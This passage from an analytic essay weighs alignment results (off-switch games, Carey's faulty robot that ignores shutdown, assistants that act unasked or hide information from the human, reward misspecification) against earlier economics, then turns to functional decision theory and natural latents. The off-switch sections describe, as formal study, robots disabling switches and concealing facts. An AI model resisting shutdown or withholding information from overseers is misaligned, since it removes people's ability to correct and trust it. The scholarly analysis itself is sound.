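0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε,

which is less than 2 if ε is above 0.4. The robot then does better by disabling the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that she allows the action, π′(U) the rate at which this rises with U, and C the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The gain from deferring is

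σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions respond to U. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The proof uses a known identity for normal distributions and takes only a few lines, so the result is a minor extension.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is more willing to defer but less useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a robot that first estimates the human's preferences from her signals. The robot never disables the off switch if she is fully rational. If she is not, it can leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

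### When the robot's reward function is wrong

The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are sound. Carey (2017) dropped this assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In his example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever the human says, and ignores her if she tells it to shut down.

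In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. She then loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases add at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45, so the average is at most −1.05.

If engineers hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which earns her 0.9 on average. But this fails if a faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the shutdown button works. Carey also considered giving robots a large reward for shutting down, but then the working robots shut down too, and the human gets nothing.

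In economics, this is a problem of hidden types. The human can't tell which robots are faulty, and an incentive meant for one type attracts both. Carey's robots are supposed to be the human's teammates, but a tenth of them have a different goal from hers, so principal–agent theory is the closer precedent for his result.

### When teammates see different things

Even a correctly programmed assistant may have reason to bypass the human. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down when it should, including that the agent knows what the human has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which each player sees something the other doesn't.

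In their main example, an assistant has some code that would delete files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which type of code it is. The four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unused is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human should approve only if she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the human, even though both players are rational and share a goal.

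If one player could tell the other what it knows, the players would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Rauba and colleagues say that unequal information is harmless when incentives are fully aligned, because the agents report truthfully. The players in this game would be truthful, but they have no way to report what they know.

Garber and colleagues also proved that better information never lowers the best payoff in these games, which they call a direct corollary of a theorem that Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya published in 2010. Less predictably, they found that giving the human more information can make the assistant consult her less. In a variation with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the human knows only the first digit, the assistant always asks her and they earn 1. When she knows the full version number, they earn 4/3, but the assistant asks about only one of the two types of code. This result extends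 the 2010 theorem, which concerned payoffs and not who makes the decision, but the extension is minor because one can solve the example by listing the possible policies.

An assistant may also have reason to hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines an action as interfering with the human's observations if another action would have the same effects but give her more information. The paper identifies three reasons for a well-meaning assistant to interfere.

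The first is to send a message. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant can communicate only by leaving a screen on or blanking it. The screen shows which of two drinks is cold. Choosing the cold one is worth 1 to the human, and guessing is worth 0.5 on average. Her lunch has a 0.5 probability of being spoiled, and only the assistant knows whether it is. Eating it is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is spoiled. If the screen always stays on, lunch is worth 0 on average whether or not she eats it, so she gets 1 on average. If the assistant blanks the screen exactly when the lunch is spoiled, and she eats only when the screen is on, she gets 11 half the time and 0.5 the other half, or 5.75 on average.

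The second reason for an assistant to hide a fact applies when the human considers only immediate rewards. Without the fact, her choice can reveal more about her preferences. Emmons and colleagues proved that this reason disappears if she plays optimally or can tell the assistant her preferences directly.

The third reason to hide information is to prevent mistakes. Suppose one option is better than another by either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and a person chooses between them according to the model of unreliable choice from the previous section, with β = 1. If she knows that the gap is 1, she picks the worse option 27% of the time. If she knows only that the gap is 5 on average, she picks it 0.7% of the time. Hiding the exact gap reduces her average loss from 0.135 to 0.033.

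The first reason seems to contradict the theorem that information never has negative value. Emmons and colleagues resolve this by judging the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions. A blank screen hides the drinks, but under the assistant's policy the human also learns about her lunch from it. Emmons and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference when judged this way. Economists had similar theorems for players with a common payoff, but only for games in which everyone moves once, simultaneously. Their theorem also covers games that continue past the first move and in which players can affect what others see, so it is at least a minor extension.

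### Rewarding only what one can measure

The last comparison concerns *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), in which a principal cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine a fixed reward that covers only some of them. Because resources are limited, improving the rewarded attributes can use up what the others need. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give necessary and sufficient conditions under which endlessly optimizing any such reward makes the principal's utility arbitrarily low.

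Steven Kerr had already made the general point in 1975, when he wrote about the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. The closest formal counterpart is Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 model of an agent with several tasks. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain, it shows that a principal should sometimes weaken the incentive for a task she can measure, to protect effort on one she can't. For example, a school might pay teachers a fixed salary because bonuses for test scores would draw time away from creative problem-solving. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also connects such models with the problem of specifying rewards for AI.

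An invented example shows what "arbitrarily low" adds. Suppose a teacher divides 10 hours between m hours of test practice and n hours of problem-solving, and the value to the school is ln m + ln n. An even split gives a value of 3.22. One hour of problem-solving gives 2.20, and 0.01 hours gives −2.30. The value falls without limit as n approaches zero. If the value were √m + √n instead, doing no problem-solving would reduce it only from 4.47 to 3.16. The principal's utility function therefore determines whether a faulty incentive is disastrous or merely wasteful.

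The remedies also differ. Economists propose weakening the incentive, because a teacher on a fixed salary may have other reasons to teach well. But halving a machine's only reward changes nothing, because the same plan still maximizes it. The economists' remedy applies only if the machine has several rewards to balance. For example, a designer might lower a self-driving car's reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for considerate driving has more influence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose letting the reward refer to every attribute, or letting the principal update it over time.

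### Verdicts on the economic comparisons

No single economic theory is the closest rival for all of these claims.

| Claim | Closest earlier theory | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two players share a reward but know different things | Team theory | Relabeling |
| Designers can't specify a complete reward | Incomplete contracting | Reformulation |
| An uncertain robot lets a rational human switch it off | Value of information | Reformulation |
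| How many human errors a deferring robot should tolerate | Value of information | Minor extension |
| A robot with a faulty reward ignores the off switch | Principal–agent models with hidden types | Minor extension |
| An assistant may consult a better-informed human less | Games with a common payoff, as of 2010 | Minor extension |
| A well-meaning assistant may hide information | Games with a common payoff, as of 2010 | Minor extension, at least |
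| An incomplete reward can cause unlimited losses | The multitask model, 1991 | Minor extension, at least |

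## Functional decision theory and earlier theories of rational commitment

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the opaque box. It holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise.

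Most decision theorists agree that the agent should maximize expected utility, but they disagree about one part of the formula:

EU(a) = Σ P(o, supposing a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

When evidential decision theorists suppose that an agent performs an act, they treat the act as evidence about the rest of the world. If the agent takes one box, it is 99% likely that the box was full, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking two boxes is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theorists suppose that only the act and its effects change. The agent's choice can't fill or empty the box, so if the box is full with probability p, taking one box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking two is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. Causal decision theorists therefore take both boxes, and usually get only $1,000.

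*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third way to suppose an act. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that the agent's reasoning computes. The agent supposes that this function has a different output, and that everything depending on the output changes with it. The predictor used an accurate model of the function, so the supposed prediction changes too, and the agent takes one box. The paper compares the agent and the model to two calculators that both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work correctly, they must show the same sum. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) also uses this link, called subjunctive dependence, to define functional decision theory (FDT).

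FDT differs from evidential decision theory when a correlation does not come from anyone's model of the agent. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, while people without it have a 1% risk. Smoking itself is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An agent who treats smoking as evidence of the lesion gets the same figures as in Newcomb's problem and refrains. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion does not depend on what her function outputs. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent could not consistently take one box and smoke, but Yudkowsky and Soares present a single rule by which an agent does both.

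### Choosing a policy instead of an act

In Parfit's hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if he believes that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival, and he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, paying has no further benefit, so causal and evidential agents both refuse. The driver can usually tell that they would and leaves them behind. The expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 for an agent who would refuse and 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 for one who would pay.

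An FDT agent pays because she does not rule out the desert even when she sees that she is in the city. She asks what would follow if her function output "pay" for this observation. One consequence is that the driver would have been more likely to pick her up.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in a 2009 blog post, makes this feature explicit. The agent chooses a whole policy and judges it by the probabilities she had before observing anything. Counterfactual mugging shows how far this goes. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid after tails. Beforehand, a policy of paying is worth

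½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950.

After the coin lands tails, paying costs the agent $100 and gains it nothing, but the updateless agent pays anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT gives the same result because it keeps heads and tails equally probable.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a formula for choosing one act at a time, although they say they prefer a version that chooses policies. The difference matters when copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose one copy sees the number 1, another sees the number 2, and each picks A or B. Both get a prize if their picks differ. If each copy considers only its own observation, it has no reason to prefer A or B, so both may pick A. An agent that compares whole policies can select "A after 1, B after 2" and always win.

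### Earlier theories

Philosophers and economists had long asked when someone should keep to a plan that no longer pays. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier defended constrained maximization, the disposition to cooperate with people one expects to cooperate, even when defecting would earn more. His argument relies on people being able to recognize each other's dispositions to some extent. Take the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, which pays 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting and 4 to a lone defector. In a population of constrained maximizers who recognize one another with probability r, and otherwise defect, each expects

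3r + (1 − r) = 1 + 2r.

An ordinary maximizer who fools them with probability f expects 1 + 3f. Constrained maximization therefore does better in expectation if r is more than 1.5 times f. Gauthier then argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990) concerns a single person over time. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and later carries it out, even if she would have chosen differently without the plan. A resolute hitchhiker pays the driver because she decided in the desert that she would.

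In 1997 the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein compared planning with acting in a puzzle about an absent-minded driver. The road has two exits that look the same, and he can't remember whether he has passed one. The first exit is worth 0, the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he has to do the same thing at each exit, his best plan is to keep driving, which earns 1. But when he reaches an exit, he may think it equally likely to be either one, so leaving appears to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. If he acts on this, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0. If he can randomize, continuing with probability c is worth 4c(1 − c) + c² at the planning stage, which reaches its maximum of 4/3 when c = 2/3. An updateless agent chooses by what was best at the planning stage.

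Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that even causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. He extended their models to include how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz describes Spohn as advising agents to bind themselves to one-boxing in advance, without knowing whether the problem will come up.

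The closest earlier theory to FDT is in Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Meacham was answering Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who had described how standard decision theory can lead to disaster. In one of their cases, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, worth ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. She loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. Arntzenius and colleagues blamed Eve's inability to bind herself to a plan, not the theory. Meacham replied that other decision rules avoid the disaster without binding, and gave one:

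CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w, supposing s) × iu(w), summed over possible worlds w.

Here s is a strategy covering every decision the agent might face, ic is her initial probability function, and iu is her initial utility function. Under cohesive decision theory, she should perform the act that the best strategy prescribes for her current decision. Meacham suggested reading ic as the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence.

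### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Hitchhiker, in the city | Counterfactual mugging, after tails | Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Two boxes | Refuse | Refuse | Defect |
| Evidential | One box | Refuse | Refuse | Cooperate |
| Constrained maximization | Not directly covered | Pay | Not directly covered | Cooperate |
| Resolute choice | One box if she planned it before the prediction | Pay if she planned to | Pay if she planned to before the toss | Cooperate if she planned it before the copying |
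| Cohesive, causal version | One box if her strategy could affect the prediction | Pay | Pay | Cooperate if her strategy could affect the copy |
| Cohesive, evidential version | One box | Pay | Pay | Cooperate |
| Functional | One box | Pay | Pay | Cooperate |
| Updateless | One box | Pay | Pay | Cooperate |

The conditions in the row for resolute choice matter most when the agent had no chance to plan. Suppose she first hears about the mugging after the coin has landed tails. A resolute agent has no plan to keep to, so she has no reason to pay. Updateless and cohesive agents still pay, because they ask which policy was best by their initial probabilities, whether or not they ever considered it. Meacham himself writes that cohesive decision theories, unlike the proposals of Gauthier and McClennen, require no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment.

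This difference makes updateless decision theory more than a new name for resolute choice. It extends Piccione and Rubinstein's planning-stage standard only slightly, by applying it to agents who never went through such a stage. Meacham's paper appeared a year after Dai's post and seven years before FDT, so it counts against the originality of FDT but not of updateless decision theory. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) had already cited Meacham's paper, and Yudkowsky and Soares list Meacham, Spohn, Gauthier and Dai among those who had explored similar ideas.

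The last three rows of the table are identical, and the match extends to a problem designed to show where evidential reasoning fails. An honest predictor knows whether an agent's house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in only two cases: the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is proof that the house is fine, so an evidential agent pays. An FDT agent refuses, because paying can't affect the termites.

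A cohesive agent also refuses to pay, even in the evidential version of the theory. Suppose she initially thinks the chance of termites is 10%. Her strategy is not evidence about termites, so the chance is the same whichever strategy she follows. If she would pay, she gets the letter only when the house is fine, and her expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = $100,900. If she would refuse, her expected loss is $100,000. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their contribution as one simple rule that outperforms causal and evidential decision theory without special adjustments, but Meacham had already published a rule that does this in most of their examples.

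To show that FDT adds something, a defender has to find cases where it disagrees with each version of cohesive decision theory. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem made the prediction before the agent was born. Meacham points out that a causal decision theorist who can bind herself still takes both boxes, because no commitment of hers could have affected the prediction. The causal version of his theory gives the same advice, but an FDT agent takes one box. Now suppose that an inherited trait makes people more likely both to follow cautious strategies and to fall ill. In the evidential version, following a cautious strategy is evidence that the agent will fall ill, which gives her a reason to be reckless, but an FDT agent ignores the correlation.

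FDT is therefore meant to agree with the evidential version when someone has modeled the agent, and with the causal version when a trait is merely correlated with her choices. Spohn's theory can do some of this by tracing the prediction and the act to a common cause. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want to link two agents on opposite sides of the universe who happen to run the same procedure without a relevant common cause.

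Meacham also proposed a way to coordinate different agents. A "global" strategy assigns a strategy to every possible agent, and each agent follows her part of the one she ranks highest. But the definition doesn't require similar agents to receive similar strategies. A selfish agent with a nearly identical twin would rank "I defect and my twin cooperates" first. Her twin would rank the reverse first, and both would defect. FDT rules this out by having the twins share an output.

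Another difference appears if the predictor uses a distant digit of π instead of the coin and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. Meacham's agents have ordinary probability functions, which already give the true digit probability 1. If it is odd, they see no benefit in a policy of paying. An agent who is initially unsure about the digit could value the policy at $4,950, as she did with the coin. For FDT to yield that value, it would need to specify which mathematical facts an agent should treat as unknown when she chooses a policy, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave that open.

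### Objections to paying

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) is an edited version of Schwarz's referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which a philosophy journal had rejected. He thinks functional decision theory (FDT) sometimes gives "insane" advice. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and will never be in this position again. The blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not one of her options.

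*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) gives a harsher example. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it. A predictor put the bomb there because he expected her to take the right box, and he errs once in a trillion trillion cases. An FDT agent takes the left box. As a policy, this saves $100 at a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death, which is worthwhile unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. MacAskill objects that she knows she is in the exceptional case. He defends a principle of guaranteed payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of each act's payoff should choose the act with the highest one.

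Defenders reply that this principle prevents agents from making good bets. Suppose a predictor offers to pay an agent $2 if a fair coin lands heads, in return for her paying him $1 if it lands tails, but he pays only people he predicts would pay him. After tails, an agent who follows MacAskill's principle keeps her dollar, so she never wins anything, while someone who would pay gains $0.50 on average. An agent who had seen neither the coin nor the bomb would choose the policies that MacAskill and Schwarz reject. The two sides disagree about whether she has any reason to follow those policies once she knows more.

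One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the cases that favor causal decision theory are impossible, because an FDT agent facing a perfect predictor never receives the blackmail. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent, states this idea in its title. Schwarz replied to the commenter that he had meant predictors who can err. Yudkowsky and Soares accept such cases. In their blackmail example, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one in a thousand of those who would refuse, an FDT agent refuses, even when she knows she was targeted by mistake.

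None of this distinguishes FDT from cohesive decision theory, since a cohesive agent also refuses the blackmailer and takes the box with the bomb. If Schwarz and MacAskill are right, both theories are wrong, but their objections do not show that one theory merely renames the other.

Schwarz's example about having children does depend on links between different agents. A man who follows FDT is sure that children would make his life miserable. He also thinks his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. In invented numbers, a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 10, and never existing 0, and there is a 95% chance that his father's choice followed the same function. If FDT's output is "no children", he exists with probability 0.05, which is worth 5. If its output is "children", he exists for certain and is miserable, which is worth 10. He therefore has children, although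 a causal decision theorist in his position would have none and enjoy a life worth 100. The commenter replied that the story would lead to an infinite regress if every generation reasoned this way. Schwarz answered that he could not see any statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in the version where the father only probably made the same choice.

### Whether FDT agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory mainly on the grounds that agents who follow it get better outcomes. They concede that someone could reward people for following any theory, so they compare theories only on "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Schwarz objects that causal decision theorists will call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box.

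He later described a companion problem, Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but the opaque one holds $1,000,000 only if the agent would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so one-boxers (people disposed to take one box in the original) leave with $1,000 and two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. Suppose that the predictors never err and that an agent meets the original problem with probability q and the revenge problem otherwise. A one-boxer's expected payoff in dollars is 1,000,000q + 1,000(1 − q), and a two-boxer's is 1,000q + 1,001,000(1 − q). The one-boxer's is larger only if q exceeds a threshold slightly above ½.

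Yudkowsky and Soares would call the revenge problem unfair, because the agent is punished for what she would do in another problem. A commenter replied more practically that people often judge someone's character to decide whether to trust them, but rarely punish trustworthiness. Schwarz wondered how much this supports FDT, since real people also care about integrity and about each other. He had argued in 2018 that an agent who follows causal decision theory will cooperate with her twin if she cares about her, and will refuse blackmail if she is proud, so an engineer could get much of the behavior FDT recommends by changing what agents want.

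The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that such comparisons miss the point, because decision theory is about which choices are sensible, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. A reader on LessWrong objected that this wins the argument by definition. Gauthier's critics could have made the same complaint about his move from a rational disposition to rational acts, so on this point the dispute over FDT is an old one. The post also argues that FDT is too underspecified to give any real recommendations.

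### Supposing that a function has a different output

If a function's output is "one box", then it is a mathematical fact that this is its output. An FDT agent who considers taking both boxes therefore has to suppose something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares write the ideal rule as

choose the a that maximizes E[U | true(FDT(P, x) = a)],

where P is the agent's probabilities, x is what she has observed, and "true" is an operation that revises P as if the statement in brackets held. They do not know how to define this operation. Their working version instead starts from a graph that shows how changing the function's output would change everything else. Causal decision theorists need a graph too, but Judea Pearl and others have explained how to infer one from observations and experiments. Nobody has done this for subjunctive dependence, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it perhaps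 the largest open problem for their theory.

Functional decision theory gives different verdicts in Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem because the graph has an arrow from the function to the prediction in the first, but none from the function to the lesion in the second. The modeler, however, has to choose which arrows to draw. The infra-Bayesian treatment of Newcomb's problem likewise relies on the modeler to describe the predictor.

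MacAskill illustrates this point with a trait that makes people take one box and also, by some physical process, puts money in the box. An FDT agent should treat the trait like the lesion and take both boxes. But if the process includes a person who looks for the trait and puts in the money, that person seems to be a predictor, so the agent should apparently take one box, although the correlations have not changed. MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. A foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive number and omits it from every negative one may be computing a different function or using a different notation.

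Schwarz's objections are more formal. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT agents did the same, supposing a false output would imply both that the box is full and that it is empty. The revised probabilities would also break the usual laws if they still gave the facts of elementary arithmetic probability 1, because those facts imply that the supposition is false. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT satisfies a theorem by James Joyce that derives expected utility from constraints on preferences and beliefs. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

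The five-and-ten problem, from agent foundations, shows that the danger is real. A program can take $5 or $10. Let S be the statement "if the program takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing". The program first searches for a proof of S, and takes the $5 if it finds one. Suppose S is provable. The program then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in standard logic any "if" statement with a false condition is true. The program's axioms therefore imply that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, which also lets FairBot cooperate with other FairBots, S is provable, so the program takes the $5.

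Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about open conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation will probably turn out to be contradictory. The comparison only partly fits, because a logical inductor can give a conjecture a reasonable probability before anyone settles it, but an agent who knows her function must also suppose outputs that she can already rule out. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no definition of probabilities conditional on false mathematical statements.

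They considered asking instead what would happen if the agent used a different function. This doesn't help, because the predictor modeled the function she really uses, so she would still have to imagine that the predictor's model of it had given a different answer.

Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition: "I am the kind of agent who chooses a in this problem." This is an ordinary possibility, so standard methods apply. But it would also bring FDT much closer to the theories it is supposed to improve on. Schwarz had complained that the paper did not discuss FDT's close resemblance to *Morals by Agreement* and to Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, and he later put FDT, Fisher's theory and Meacham's in one family. The theory again treats some inherited traits as reasons to act if the supposition is treated as evidence, and it loses the link between distant agents who have no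 common cause if the supposition is treated causally.

The advice to act as one would have wanted to bind oneself was therefore not new in 2017, and presenting it as FDT's contribution relabels Meacham's theory. The idea of supposing that the agent's decision function had a different output is at least a reformulation, because it leads people to ask which parts of the world depend on an agent's reasoning and which are merely correlated with it. Whether FDT is also an extension is undecided. A defender could settle the question with a method that works out, from a description of the predictor and the lesion without arrows marking what depends on what, that only the predictor depends on the agent's function.

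## Natural latents and earlier measures of shared information

John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same abstract concepts, including most of the ones people use. If so, an AI system may already have concepts that match the ones people need to tell it what they want. The theory of natural latents, the most developed mathematical part of this work, describes what two minds have to share for their concepts to match, but information theorists had been measuring what two variables share since the 1970s.

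### Alice's concepts and Bob's

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a model of the same world. Their models make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but each model explains them with its own latent variable, a quantity the agent infers rather than observes, such as a temperature. The paper asks when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, meaning that anyone who knows the value of his latent can work out the value of hers.

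Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent fully explains why X₁ and X₂ are related. A natural latent Λ meets this condition and one more:

- Mediation: given the value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: one can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature nearly meets both conditions for two distant regions of a gas at equilibrium. It can be measured in either region, and given the temperature, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about those in the other.

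### What information theorists already had

Let H(X) be Shannon's entropy of X in bits, and H(X|Y) the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The mutual information of X and Y is the reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y).

Mutual information is an amount, and X and Y may not share any variable that carries exactly that much information. Three older ideas come closer to identifying such a variable.

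A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity. For independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the flips adds no information about the bias.

In 1973 Gács and Körner considered variables that satisfy redundancy, meaning that one can calculate them from X alone and also from Y alone. Their common information, K, is the entropy of the most informative such variable. In 1975 Wyner considered variables that satisfy mediation, meaning that X and Y are independent given the variable's value. His common information, C, is the least information about X and Y that such a variable can carry.

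The three measures satisfy K ≤ I ≤ C. An exact natural latent exists only when all three are equal. Because such a latent meets both requirements, it carries exactly the mutual information.

The measures are equal if X and Y can each be split into a private part and a shared part V, so that the private parts are independent given V. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) recounts that Wyner's paper already described this case and credited the description to M. Kaplan. Wentworth and Lorell's condition for an exact natural latent is the same, since it requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given the value of something that both determine.

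In their cryptography paper *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014) give another test. For each variable, they merge any values that lead to the same predictions about the other variable. This reduces X to its smallest sufficient statistic for predicting Y, and Y to its smallest sufficient statistic for predicting X. The three measures are equal exactly when each statistic determines the other.

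### One shared bit and two noisy bits

Suppose A, B and C are independent fair coin tosses, X₁ is the pair (A, B) and X₂ is the pair (A, C). Each pair has 2 bits of entropy and the two together have 3, so their mutual information is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit. Either pair determines A, and the pairs are independent given A. A is therefore an exact natural latent, and the measures K, I and C all equal 1 bit. The merging test also leaves only A on each side, because B doesn't affect predictions about X₂ and C doesn't affect predictions about X₁.

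Now suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair bits that differ with probability 0.1. The entropy of an event with probability 0.1 is h(0.1) = 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

K is zero because all four combinations of the two bits are possible. If f(X₁) always equals g(X₂), then f(0) and f(1) must each equal both g(0) and g(1). So f(X₁) is constant and carries no information.

Wyner's best mediator is a hidden fair bit W. X₁ and X₂ are copies of W, and each copy has an independent chance b of being flipped. They differ when exactly one of them is flipped, so 2b(1 − b) must equal 0.1, which makes b about 0.053. Then

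C = 1 + h(0.1) − 2h(b) = 1 + 0.469 − 0.596 = 0.873.

| | K | I | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared bit, one private bit each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair bits that differ with probability 0.01 | 0 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Fair bits that differ with probability 0.1 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* argues that a theory of natural latents has to cover approximate latents, because even 1% noise destroys exact ones. Any claim that the theory is new therefore depends mostly on how it handles approximation and translation between agents.

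### The theorems on translation

The main theorem is that any variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines any variable that is redundant between them. To prove the exact case, suppose Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ equals both f(X₁) and g(X₂). Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are too. But both equal Λ′, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Λ′ is therefore constant given Λ, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

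If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent, which mediates by assumption, determines it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ no longer varies once its value is known, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if she can work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which means it is redundant. Therefore, only natural latents guarantee translation.

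The theorem also holds approximately:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent given Bob's. The first term on the right is Bob's mediation error, the dependence that his latent leaves unexplained. The other two are Alice's redundancy errors.

In the noisy-bits example, if Alice uses Wyner's hidden bit W as her latent, each of her redundancy errors is h(b) = 0.298 bits. If Bob's latent mediates exactly, knowing it leaves at most 0.596 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about W. When the noisy bits differ only 1% of the time, this limit falls to 0.091 bits, so Bob's latent almost determines Alice's. The limit distinguishes the two cases, while K is zero in both.

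Wentworth and Lorell proved the inequality using diagrams of how variables depend on each other. The post *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves it in a few lines from standard inequalities. Information theorists had already studied common information for other purposes, such as compressing data and generating secret keys. The theorem is therefore a minor extension of earlier work, and Wentworth and Lorell deserve most of their credit for asking when one agent's explanation determines another's.

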